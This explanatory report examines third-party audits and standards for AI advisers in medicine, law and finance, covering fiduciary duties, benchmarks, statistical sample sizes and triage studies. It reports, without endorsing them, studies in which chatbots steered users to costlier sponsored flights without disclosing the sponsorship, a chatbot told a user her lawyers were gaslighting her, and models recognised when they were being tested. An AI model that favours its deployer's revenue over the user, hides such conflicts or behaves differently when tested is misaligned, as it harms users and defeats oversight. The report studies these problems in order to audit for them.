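# Third-party audits and preemptive standards for AI advisers in medicine, law and finance

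## AI advisers, professional duties and what an audit is

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a person medical, legal or financial advice, or acts on such advice, directly or through a professional. Examples include a general chatbot that answers a question about chest pain, a program that trades in someone's retirement account, and a research tool that a lawyer consults before writing to a client. Such advice used to come only from licensed people, who owed their clients duties that courts and licensing bodies could enforce, but software holds no licence. One proposal for partly replacing these safeguards is the third-party audit, in which a body independent of both the developer (the company that trains the model or builds the product) and the deployer (the hospital, firm, bank or company that offers it) examines the system against written criteria, preferably before release.

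Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability dispute with her insurer and wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer told her she could not, because she had signed a release and the court had dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning permanently. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she then uploaded her correspondence with her lawyers to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and asked whether they were gaslighting her. The reply was that they were, and she fired them. She went back to court without a lawyer and used ChatGPT to help her produce 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena.

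Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI, accusing it of interfering with the settlement contract, practising law without a licence and abusing the court's process. The insurer is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. OpenAI responded that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever". These are an opponent's allegations, and the chatbot's side of the conversation may look different when read in full.

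Dela Torre's position changed when she moved from her lawyer to ChatGPT, whoever is right about the lawsuit. If her lawyer had misread the release, she could have sued him for malpractice and complained to the authority that licensed him. He had to keep her papers confidential, and he could not lawfully advise her to drop the case for his own benefit. It is far from clear that anyone owed her these protections when she used ChatGPT. The lawsuit will not settle what OpenAI owed her either, because the plaintiff is the company on the other side of her dispute.

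### Care, loyalty and confidentiality

Dela Torre was asking partly about the law of settlements, but she also suspected her own lawyers and wanted to know whose side they were on. A fiduciary is someone legally bound to put another person's interests before their own within a relationship of trust. *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (Galoob and Leib, 2018) traces the idea to power. The fiduciary has discretion over the beneficiary's affairs, which leaves the beneficiary open to exploitation, and loyalty is the core of the duties that follow.

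The duty of care is the duty to work with competence and diligence. The duty of loyalty is the duty to serve the client's interests and to avoid or disclose conflicts with one's own. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay published in January by the US law firm ZwillGen, gives the examples of a lawyer who misses a filing deadline, which may breach the duty of care, and a lawyer who conceals a conflict, which may breach the duty of loyalty. An adviser can meet the duty of care while breaching the duty of loyalty. For example, an adviser might recommend a sound fund over an identical cheaper one because the more expensive one pays a commission. A test of the quality of the advice would not detect this breach.

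Confidentiality is the duty to keep what a client discloses secret and not use it for other purposes. Lawyers' clients also have privilege, which stops a court from forcing their confidential exchanges with their lawyers into evidence, but a client can lose it by entering the same information into software. Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY Rules That AI-Generated Documents Are Not Privileged* describes how Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a federal criminal case, typed what his lawyers had told him into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and used it to write reports on his defence strategy. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could inspect the exchanges with Claude. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) reports the judge's reasons, which were that communications with the consumer version of Claude were not confidential and that Heppner had not acted at his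 lawyers' direction. Dela Torre's upload of her lawyers' letters looks vulnerable to the same reasoning.

Not every professional owes these duties in the same form. In the United States, lawyers and investment advisers are clearly fiduciaries; the Supreme Court recognised investment advisers' fiduciary status in 1963. Brokers, who may sell the same products to the same people, are covered by Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 Securities and Exchange Commission rule. They must act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, but they generally have no continuing duty to monitor the account. The status of physicians is less clear. California's Supreme Court held in *Moore v. Regents* (1990) that a doctor must disclose personal interests that might affect medical judgment. Ten years later, in *Neade v. Portes*, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let a widow sue separately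 for breach of fiduciary duty over a doctor's undisclosed financial incentives, because that claim duplicated her malpractice claim. An auditor checking a medical chatbot for "loyalty" would therefore have less settled law to work from than one checking an investment adviser.

The question of whether software can meet such a standard predates chatbots. In *Algorithms & Fiduciaries*, Lightbourne asked it about automated financial planners, and also asked who should be liable when they fail. According to a notice about Morga's *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance* (2026) on the site of certified financial planners' professional body, AI cannot fulfil the fiduciary duty because it lacks a complete understanding of a person's finances, goals and circumstances. This objection is about care, and it weakens if the software has every bank statement. Even then, the software could steer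 the client towards the funds of the bank that runs it.

### When the professional drops out

ZwillGen's essay is about what happens to the duty of loyalty when software takes the professional's place. It starts from the "learned intermediary", a term from US product liability law, where a drug maker can usually satisfy its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, who is supposed to understand the warning and apply it to the patient. ZwillGen extends the term to any professional who selects, interprets and applies a tool's output for a client. Others have narrower responsibilities: the firm answers for supervision, the toolmaker answers for defects, and regulators can revoke a licence. In ZwillGen's account, only the professional owes loyalty directly to the client.

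When AI is used as a tool, it drafts, suggests or predicts, and a professional still decides. An AI agent makes the decision itself and carries it out, for instance by placing a trade, adjusting a dose or sending a legal notice. A firm may still name a human supervisor, but ZwillGen gives the hypothetical example of an adviser nominally in charge of 10,000 AI-managed accounts, and puts that person's real judgment over any single decision at "effectively zero". In a 2,000-hour working year, the adviser could spend at most twelve minutes on each account.

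ZwillGen claims that the duty of loyalty then "functionally disappears". That seems too strong, since the essay also accepts that the deploying firm keeps its fiduciary duties to the client. But the client does lose the person who would have exercised loyalty case by case and noticed when the firm's incentives conflicted with the client's interests. Product liability is a poor replacement because it deals with safety and defects, and a product can work as intended and injure nobody while still sacrificing the user's interests for profit.

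Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, written in April 2026, is more hopeful about existing law. "A doctor bot is not a doctor", Marks grants, and users may reasonably expect less of it. But courts already decide case by case whether a new kind of relationship is fiduciary, and Marks would have them look at how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people in fact rely on it. The resulting duties would fall on the deployer, within the scope of what the system undertook to do:

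- loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance;
- care would require competence matched to the system's purpose and real abilities;
- confidentiality would bar unauthorised sale or disclosure of what users reveal.

If Marks is right, the gap is narrower than ZwillGen fears. But courts mostly apply these duties after someone has discovered a breach, and people may never notice one biased recommendation among thousands of sound ones.

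The division between tool and agent also leaves out software that people use without a professional. Dela Torre's chatbot was not an agent in ZwillGen's sense, because she filed the motions herself. It was not a professional's tool either, because she acted as her own intermediary, without professional training. When people ask software directly, the professional can drop out long before the software gains any power to act.

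ZwillGen's remedies include extending fiduciary duties to developers and widening the legal meaning of a product defect. In a single sentence among the supporting measures, the essay suggests that regulators might require third-party audits before deployment in professional settings. It also calls preemptive standards "essential" for fiduciary roles. A preemptive standard is a requirement set before a type of product has caused widespread known harm, and whether that is wise is disputed. The essay doesn't specify who would do the audits or what they would look for. It also warns that "you cannot easily audit loyalty by reviewing outcomes" in the way one can audit accuracy. An audit that checked only accuracy would therefore miss loyalty, the duty whose loss prompted the proposal.

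### How many people use AI advisers

About half of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, similarly found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

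Fewer people use AI for financial or legal advice than for medical advice. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports Gallup's finding that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI. Only three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so the share of all adults who had used AI for it is nearer 13 or 14%. Just 3% of adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. In Britain, JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. Some asked, as Dela Torre did, whether their solicitor's conduct was reasonable.

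Some of these users have nobody else to ask, but others do. Among Americans whom Gallup classes as financially stressed, 21% of those who sought guidance had used AI and 14% had used a professional adviser, compared with 15% and 60% among the financially fulfilled. About a fifth of people who use AI for health information told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason. But Kikuchi and colleagues found that chatbot use for health was more common among upper-income adults (48%) than lower-income ones (28%), and only 6% of JUSTICE's British chatbot users, around 14 people, had relied on the chatbot alone.

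Professionals have adopted AI more widely than their clients. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023; its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 doctors. Estimates for lawyers are less consistent. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) had more than 700 respondents, while the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) found that 62% used AI, up from 30%. Of the Texas attorneys who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT, a general product that their clients can also use.

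Professionals still mostly use AI as a tool. InvestmentNews' *Future-ready advisors bet on AI, integrated tech, and alts, Orion survey finds* reports that about three-quarters of financial advisory firms were using AI in December 2025, but only 6% had moved to agentic workflows. Structured Retail Products' *AI adoption rises among advisers*, on a spring 2026 survey of 783 advisers, likewise describes caution about letting AI pick products or portfolios. The supervisor with 10,000 accounts was therefore still a forecast at the start of 2026, though the 6% figure is now a year old. A more immediate problem is that the learned intermediary may have little training in AI. The D.C. Bar reminds lawyers that they remain responsible for reviewing and verifying the final output, and cites an industry survey in which 54% of firms had no structured AI training.

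### What an audit is

People use "audit" for almost any test of an AI system, but the word has narrower meanings that are useful to distinguish. The example of a dairy can illustrate all of them.

- **Evaluation** is measurement. A laboratory counts the bacteria in a sample of milk and reports a number.
- **An audit** compares evidence with stated requirements and reaches a conclusion. An inspector arrives with a written hygiene standard, goes through the dairy's records, equipment and samples, and reports where the dairy falls short.
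- **Certification** is the formal statement that something meets a standard, like the organic label on the carton.
- **Accreditation** is a check on the checker. A national body examines whether the organisation that awards the organic label is competent and impartial. (Hospitals use the word differently: an "accredited" hospital has itself passed an inspection.)

If a developer reports that its medical chatbot answered 92% of a set of test questions correctly, that is an evaluation. An audit would also require someone to decide beforehand which questions to use and what score is good enough, and then to confirm that patients will get the version that was tested. The audit criteria are the written requirements. The assurance level is how much confidence the conclusion deserves, given the access and evidence behind it. An auditor who has read only the developer's own documents cannot support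 as firm a conclusion as one who has tested the working product.

The other distinction is who does the checking. The dairy's staff make a first-party check when they read the thermometer on the milk tank each morning. A supermarket makes a second-party check when it sends its own inspector to a dairy it buys from. The organic inspector, who works for neither, makes a third-party check. With AI advisers, a developer's tests of its own model are first-party, and a hospital's trial of a system it may buy is second-party.

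Second-party checks protect the duty of care better than the duty of loyalty. A hospital or bank has good reason to find out whether its software makes mistakes, because it will have to deal with the consequences. But a bank has much less reason to object if the software quietly favours the bank's own products.

Medicine, finance, law and general AI legislation already have checks of their own, built for different purposes and mostly before anyone was asking a chatbot for a diagnosis. The same questions can be put to each of them:

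1. What triggers the check: a planned release, a change to the product, a marketing claim, a complaint?
2. Who does it, and how independent are they of the developer and the deployer?
3. Against what criteria?
4. With what access to the system, its instructions, its records and the people who built it?
5. Who pays?
6. What follows failure? The answer could be anything from a blocked sale to a private letter.
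7. Does anyone test loyalty, or only whether the advice is good?

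## Testing whether the advice is good enough

Suppose a hospital wants to offer patients a chatbot that tells them how urgently a new symptom needs attention. An auditor checking its competence would start by writing down the intended use and users, such as adults typing at home in English with no nurse reading along. The auditor would then collect cases that resemble theirs, agree with experts on what a good answer contains, and decide how much worse one mistake is than another. Finally, the auditor would choose a comparator (what the chatbot has to match or beat) and a pass mark. These choices can change a score more than switching models does. The US Food and Drug Administration has suggested a similar process called a "competency assessment".

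### Choosing cases and grading answers

The most carefully built medical example is NOHARM, which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) describe in *First, do NOHARM* and have since updated to include systems from 2026. They began with 4,356 real "electronic consults" at Stanford, messages in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Three physicians sampled these at random, looking for questions with enough detail and clinical importance, and found 149. Specialists then approved 100, ten in each of ten specialties. The cases keep much of the messiness of real medicine, but reviewers adjusted the recommendations or filled in missing details for 61% of them.

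OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) started from 15,079 examples of doctors' conversations with a chatbot. It deliberately over-represented the ones that were difficult for OpenAI's models, by a factor of about 3.5, and in about a third of the final examples, physicians were trying to make the model fail. That is a good way to track progress, but a hospital can't use the resulting score to estimate how often its doctors will get a bad answer in everyday use. An audit needs ordinary cases to estimate error rates and hard ones to find weaknesses, and it shouldn't average the two.

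The next step is to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. Wu and colleagues had eight language models propose actions a doctor might take in each case, then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A good answer recommends actions rated 7 or above and avoids those rated 3 or below. Mistakes are worse the further the action's rating is from the middle. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counts as severe, provided all three physicians agreed.

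This scheme counts omissions as possible errors. Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent models and four specialised clinical tools and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, did best. The worst figure doesn't mean that a quarter of patients would come to harm, because the grading was strict. An answer that implied a follow-up visit without mentioning it could be marked as an omission. A doctor would know to arrange the visit, but a patient reading alone might not.

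Any such weighting depends on someone's judgment. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes rubrics like HealthBench's because physicians weight each point without a transparent reason, and it proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines instead. That would make the weights easier to trace, but they would then depend on the judgment of guideline committees, who did not have the particular patient in mind.

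Software usually does the grading, because no panel of doctors could read every answer from every model. Wu and colleagues checked their grading software against physicians on 1,410 labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the software and the physicians scored 0.80, while the physicians scored 0.78 with each other. But the software only had to match actions to a list. AI judges may hardly agree with each other when they give answers an absolute score. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser that put agreement between models at 0.042.

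*MDIA* (2026) is unusually candid about how scores change for reasons unrelated to medicine. It reports a developer's tests of its own diagnostic product on HealthBench Professional's 525 cases. When the test software passed on only the last message of each conversation, which dropped earlier context in 115 cases, the product scored about six points lower. Cutting its answers from an average of 4,383 characters to 2,789 raised the score by one point with GPT-5.4 as the grader and lowered it by nearly two with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another change raised the score by 3.4 points in a trial on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 points on the full set. The product's lead over OpenAI's own system was 3.7 points. An auditor who lets the developer choose such settings therefore gives it considerable room to influence the result.

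### Compared with whom?

For a hospital buying a new AI tool, doctors using the tool they already have are a better comparison than the obvious one, an average professional working without AI. Unaided professionals are becoming rare, since four in five American physicians now use AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a comparison with unaided physicians on HealthBench Professional, in which OpenAI's product scored 59.0 and the physicians scored 43.7, although the physicians had unlimited time and web access. This doesn't mean that doctors get most questions wrong. Rubrics reward completeness, and a busy specialist writing to a colleague probably leaves out whatever the colleague already knows.

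At the other extreme, the models can be compared with no adviser at all. Wu and colleagues found that if the doctor did nothing, there was potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, which was worse than every model they tested. They are right to ask what the models should be compared with, but these patients' own doctors had thought them worth a specialist's attention, so doing nothing was bound to look worse than it would for people with mild sore throats.

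An AI adviser's intended use should determine what it is compared with, because developers will be tempted to pick the most flattering comparison. A public chatbot should be compared with whatever its users would otherwise have done. Many could have seen a doctor, since health use of chatbots is more common among richer Americans than poorer ones (see the previous section).

Somebody then has to set a pass mark, because a leaderboard only ranks products. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each case, does set a minimum for each answer. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria, a threshold calibrated by physicians, scores zero. But a high average can still hide a few disastrous answers, so a pass mark also needs a separate limit on serious errors, meaning advice that would probably cause lasting harm to health, rights or savings if followed. A product that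 exceeds this limit should fail, however well it does otherwise.

An auditor also cannot rely on the system to flag its own mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the auditor runs 300 cases and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

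If a product makes no serious errors in 300 test cases, the upper bound on its error rate, 3/*n*, is 1%, so it could still make up to 10,000 serious errors in a million consultations. To support a claim of fewer than 1 serious error per 1,000 consultations, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases with no serious errors, and more if one occurs.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to support "under 1 in 100" | "Under 1 in 1,000" | "Under 1 in 10,000" |
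|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 | 77,500 |

A rule of "3,000 cases, no errors allowed" would also fail some good products. A product with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, would still make at least one error in about a quarter of such tests. It makes sense to decide beforehand how many extra cases to run after a first error, so that nobody negotiates the number afterwards.

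This calculation assumes that the test cases are independent. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are made up of 100 cases and ten variants of each. A system that mishandles a case will often mishandle its variants too, so the benchmark is closer to 100 independent cases than 1,100, and a system that made no errors on it could still have a true error rate of about 3%. The calculation also assumes that the cases resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in the test as outside it, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests.

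Expert time is the other constraint. NOHARM's 100 core cases required 12,747 physician ratings. At that rate, 3,000 cases would require about 380,000. An auditor could save time by having software screen the answers and experts read only those it flags as alarming, but the claim of 1 in 1,000 would then depend on the software catching every alarming answer.

### Half of all emergencies, or two scenarios

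In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' medical questions. Its first independent safety evaluation, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), came within weeks. For that evaluation, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 39 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care, for a total of 1,248 prompts. The chatbot had to answer each with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

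News reports said that ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. According to the study's supplementary tables, that figure represents 33 of 64 responses, all about two scenarios. The chatbot underrated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. The reported rate would have been 88% with only the asthma scenario and 16% with only the diabetes one. In four more obvious emergencies (a stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), the chatbot chose D in all 128 responses. That is reassuring about those four emergencies but gives little evidence of how it would rate others.

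Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the answer format had affected the results. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they ran 60 of the original vignettes through six general models. On the four vignettes behind the headline figure (two scenarios, each in two versions), the models underrated 17% of emergencies with the original prompt. They underrated 50% when the same facts came as a patient's message and they could reply freely, and 21% when they got the patient's message but had to answer with a letter.

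Every free-text "miss" was advice to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as C. Whether that is a dangerous error or a reasonable reading of "urgent" depends on how soon the patient is seen. The format could also have the opposite effect. In an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

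So the 51.6% does not estimate the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. The asthma result is harder to dismiss, because all eight errors that the six models made with the original prompt were also about asthma. A pre-release audit that found 28 failures in 32 attempts on such a common illness would have been well worth its fee, even if its overall percentage meant little.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' design also shows how to test subgroups. A paired test gives a system two cases that are identical except for one factor, such as the patient's race, so any consistent difference in the advice must come from that factor. In their clear-cut urgent cases, the chatbot underrated the urgency of 14.3% of cases with White patients and 17.0% of those with Black patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a large one. The odds of being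 underrated could have been anywhere from half as high for Black patients to more than seven times as high.

Family and friends had a much clearer effect. When they played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the share of recommendations that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. In a case of suicidal thoughts in which the patient had identified a method, the chatbot displayed its crisis message in all 16 runs without laboratory results and in none of the 16 runs with them. Few auditors would have thought to test suicidal patients who provide laboratory results as a separate subgroup.

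The rule of three applies to each subgroup separately. If only 30 of the 300 patients in an audit are over 80, finding no serious errors in their consultations is still compatible with a serious error in about one consultation in ten for that age group.

### Lawyers' questions and analysts' questions

The best-known accuracy test in law, from 2024, is now out of date. Researchers at Stanford put more than 200 queries to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, whose marketing had suggested that their products avoided invented citations. Depending on the tool, between about 17% and 33% of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The figure for GPT-4 without a legal database was around 43%.

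By the following summer, all four AI products in a Vals AI test of legal research had outperformed lawyers, and they scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals, an American company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 US legal research questions to three specialised products and to ChatGPT, as its *Industry Reports* describes. The baseline was the average lawyer working without generative AI. The rubric covered whether an answer was correct, supported by its citations and easy to understand (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*).

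That is progress, but it doesn't show that the tools in the Stanford study have improved, because the market leaders didn't take part. Participation was voluntary, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. If vendors can withhold their results after seeing them, the published scores will make the field look better than it is, and a required audit would remove that option.

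Most of the questions also seemed to have a single answer, and the lawyers needed little time for them, according to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*. Vals's earlier report, from February 2025, covered a wider range of work. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* says that the AI tools beat the lawyers on easy cases but fell short on complex ones, and that lawyers were still better at editing contracts and searching company filings. Both reports tested work that lawyers do. A high score on Vals's 200 questions would give an auditor little evidence of how a chatbot would handle a different sort of question, like the one from Graciela Dela Torre, who asked ChatGPT whether her lawyers were gaslighting her.

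The same gap is wider in finance. Vals's Finance Agent benchmark, published in 2025, has 537 questions of the kind a junior analyst might get, most of which require searching company filings. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly, and newer models have done better. But a model could score 100% and still tell a 62-year-old with credit card debt to lock her savings into an annuity. Testing for that would require invented clients with ages, debts, dependants and a dislike of risk, and a panel of planners to agree on which recommendations are unsuitable. NOHARM's method would work well here, since for many households the costly mistake is also an omission, such as never mentioning the employer's pension match.

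### Testing the people as well

The results above all come from systems that were given complete questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when members of the public ask the questions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to act out, drawn from a set of ten, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

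Working alone from the full text, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts suggest why. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The chatbots suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, a third of which were correct, and users struggled to pick the right one. Two people described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

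The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all long out of date. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so the 34.5% is not a reliable figure for chatbots today. The study's findings about testing methods are less dated. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with simulated ones, a popular and much cheaper approach. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real people. Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting how real people did. A test of a chatbot meant for the public therefore has to include members of the public.

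Professionals are supposed to catch an AI's mistakes as learned intermediaries, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews evidence that those mistakes can mislead them too. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment exaggerates the everyday danger, because 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong and no patient's health depended on the answer. Training may not solve the problem either. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received faulty advice still reasoned worse.

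Reviewers can also become less careful when the AI flags nothing. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes radiologists reading 758 examinations, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI support. With AI support, they raised far fewer false alarms, but they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught only 16 they had missed. AI can also repeat a doctor's errors, so it may not provide an independent second opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), models often repeated a harmful next step proposed in a clinician's notes.

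Doctors also fail to use good advice. Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians work through NOHARM cases with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4 and with any tool they liked, in randomised order. Access to AI improved their plans. But they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average and often left out its sound recommendations, so they still scored below the best models working alone. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI's. The radiologists, however, should not have accepted every suggestion. Doctors need to know which suggestions to take, and access to a good model doesn't give them that skill.

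An auditor can therefore test the claim that "a professional reviews every answer", for example by slipping known errors into the reviewers' normal queue and counting how many they miss. If a tool gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases and its reviewers catch half of it, clients still receive it in 1 case in 200. Nearly all of these experiments involve doctors, and it would be rash to assume that a paralegal or a financial adviser with several hundred accounts does better.

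### What the strongest evidence costs

The most convincing test of medical AI to date measured what happened to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

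The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer found between screenings because the last one missed it or because it grew afterwards. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance that, to pass, the rate with AI must not be more than 20% higher. Allowing for chance, it could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the system passed narrowly. Radiologists with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

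This design deals with most of the problems described above. The trial used real cases and real radiologists, and compared AI-supported screening with the service that women would otherwise have received. It didn't need a rubric because the cancers eventually became apparent. It needed a large number of women because interval cancers are rare. At these rates, 53,000 women per group produce only about 80 or 90. Even at that size, the trial could not show whether AI-supported screening saves lives, because mortality was not among its outcomes.

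The study also took almost five years. The first women entered in April 2021 and the last in December 2022. The researchers then had to wait for the next round of screening, which Swedish women usually have every 18 months to two years. The results on interval cancer appeared in January 2026, the same month that ChatGPT Health was launched, tested and found inadequate on asthma. A screening program can wait that long if the product stays much the same, but a chatbot would have been replaced several times before the results came in.

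The Swedish researchers published an interim safety analysis of the first 80,000 women before the final results. It showed that detection had not fallen and that the radiologists' reading workload had dropped by 44%. An AI adviser could go through similar stages, with a few thousand graded cases and a randomised trial with several hundred real users before release, then a count of actual harm among the first clients.

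## Testing loyalty to the client and the handling of client information

A chatbot could pass every test described so far and still work against the people who use it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as travel-booking assistants. (This is a different Wu from the one who led NOHARM.) The system prompt, the instructions a deployer gives a model before any user arrives, encouraged each model to favour certain sponsoring airlines but did not require it to. A user then asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost nearly half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

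In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and many models still brought up the sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Ordinary benchmarks barely detect this kind of behaviour. According to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing a chatbot to work advertisements into its answers lowered its scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks, a drop that an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

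Loyalty is harder to audit than accuracy, which experts can test by agreeing on a good answer in advance. If a bank's chatbot recommends an annuity to a retired teacher, experts can't tell from the answer alone whether it would have done so if the bank earned nothing from annuities. To find out, the auditor needs to either read the internal documents about the chatbot or run the same case again without the commission.

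### Reading the documents

Auditors can sensibly start with the documents, because most conflicts of interest begin as a written business decision. Revenue contracts show who pays the deployer and for what. The system prompt contains the deployer's instructions to the model. Training objectives show what the developer rewarded, which might be correct answers, satisfied users or longer conversations. Ranking rules determine which products reach the model and in what order.

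Such a review could find practices like those behind Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, a program that chooses and manages a client's investments. In 2022, three subsidiaries of the American broker agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Schwab had advertised the robo-adviser as having no advisory or hidden fees. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the program kept part of every portfolio in cash and moved the cash to Schwab's own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

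The cash made up between 6% and 29.4% of client assets, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). If Schwab's bank earned, as a made-up example, two percentage points more on its loans than it paid in interest on the cash, Schwab would have made between $120 and $588 a year from a client with $100,000, on a service that supposedly had no fees. Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. Its own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk.

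An auditor with the public disclosure, the internal analysis and the arrangement with the bank could have found the conflict without running the software. An expert looking at one of these portfolios might have found nothing wrong, since many sensible investors hold some cash. Clients filed a class action accusing Schwab of breaching its fiduciary duty by keeping too much of their money in cash, but a federal judge in California dismissed it six days before the SEC announced its order, as ThinkAdvisor (2022) reports. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, but seven years after the launch it had to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures, advertising and marketing.

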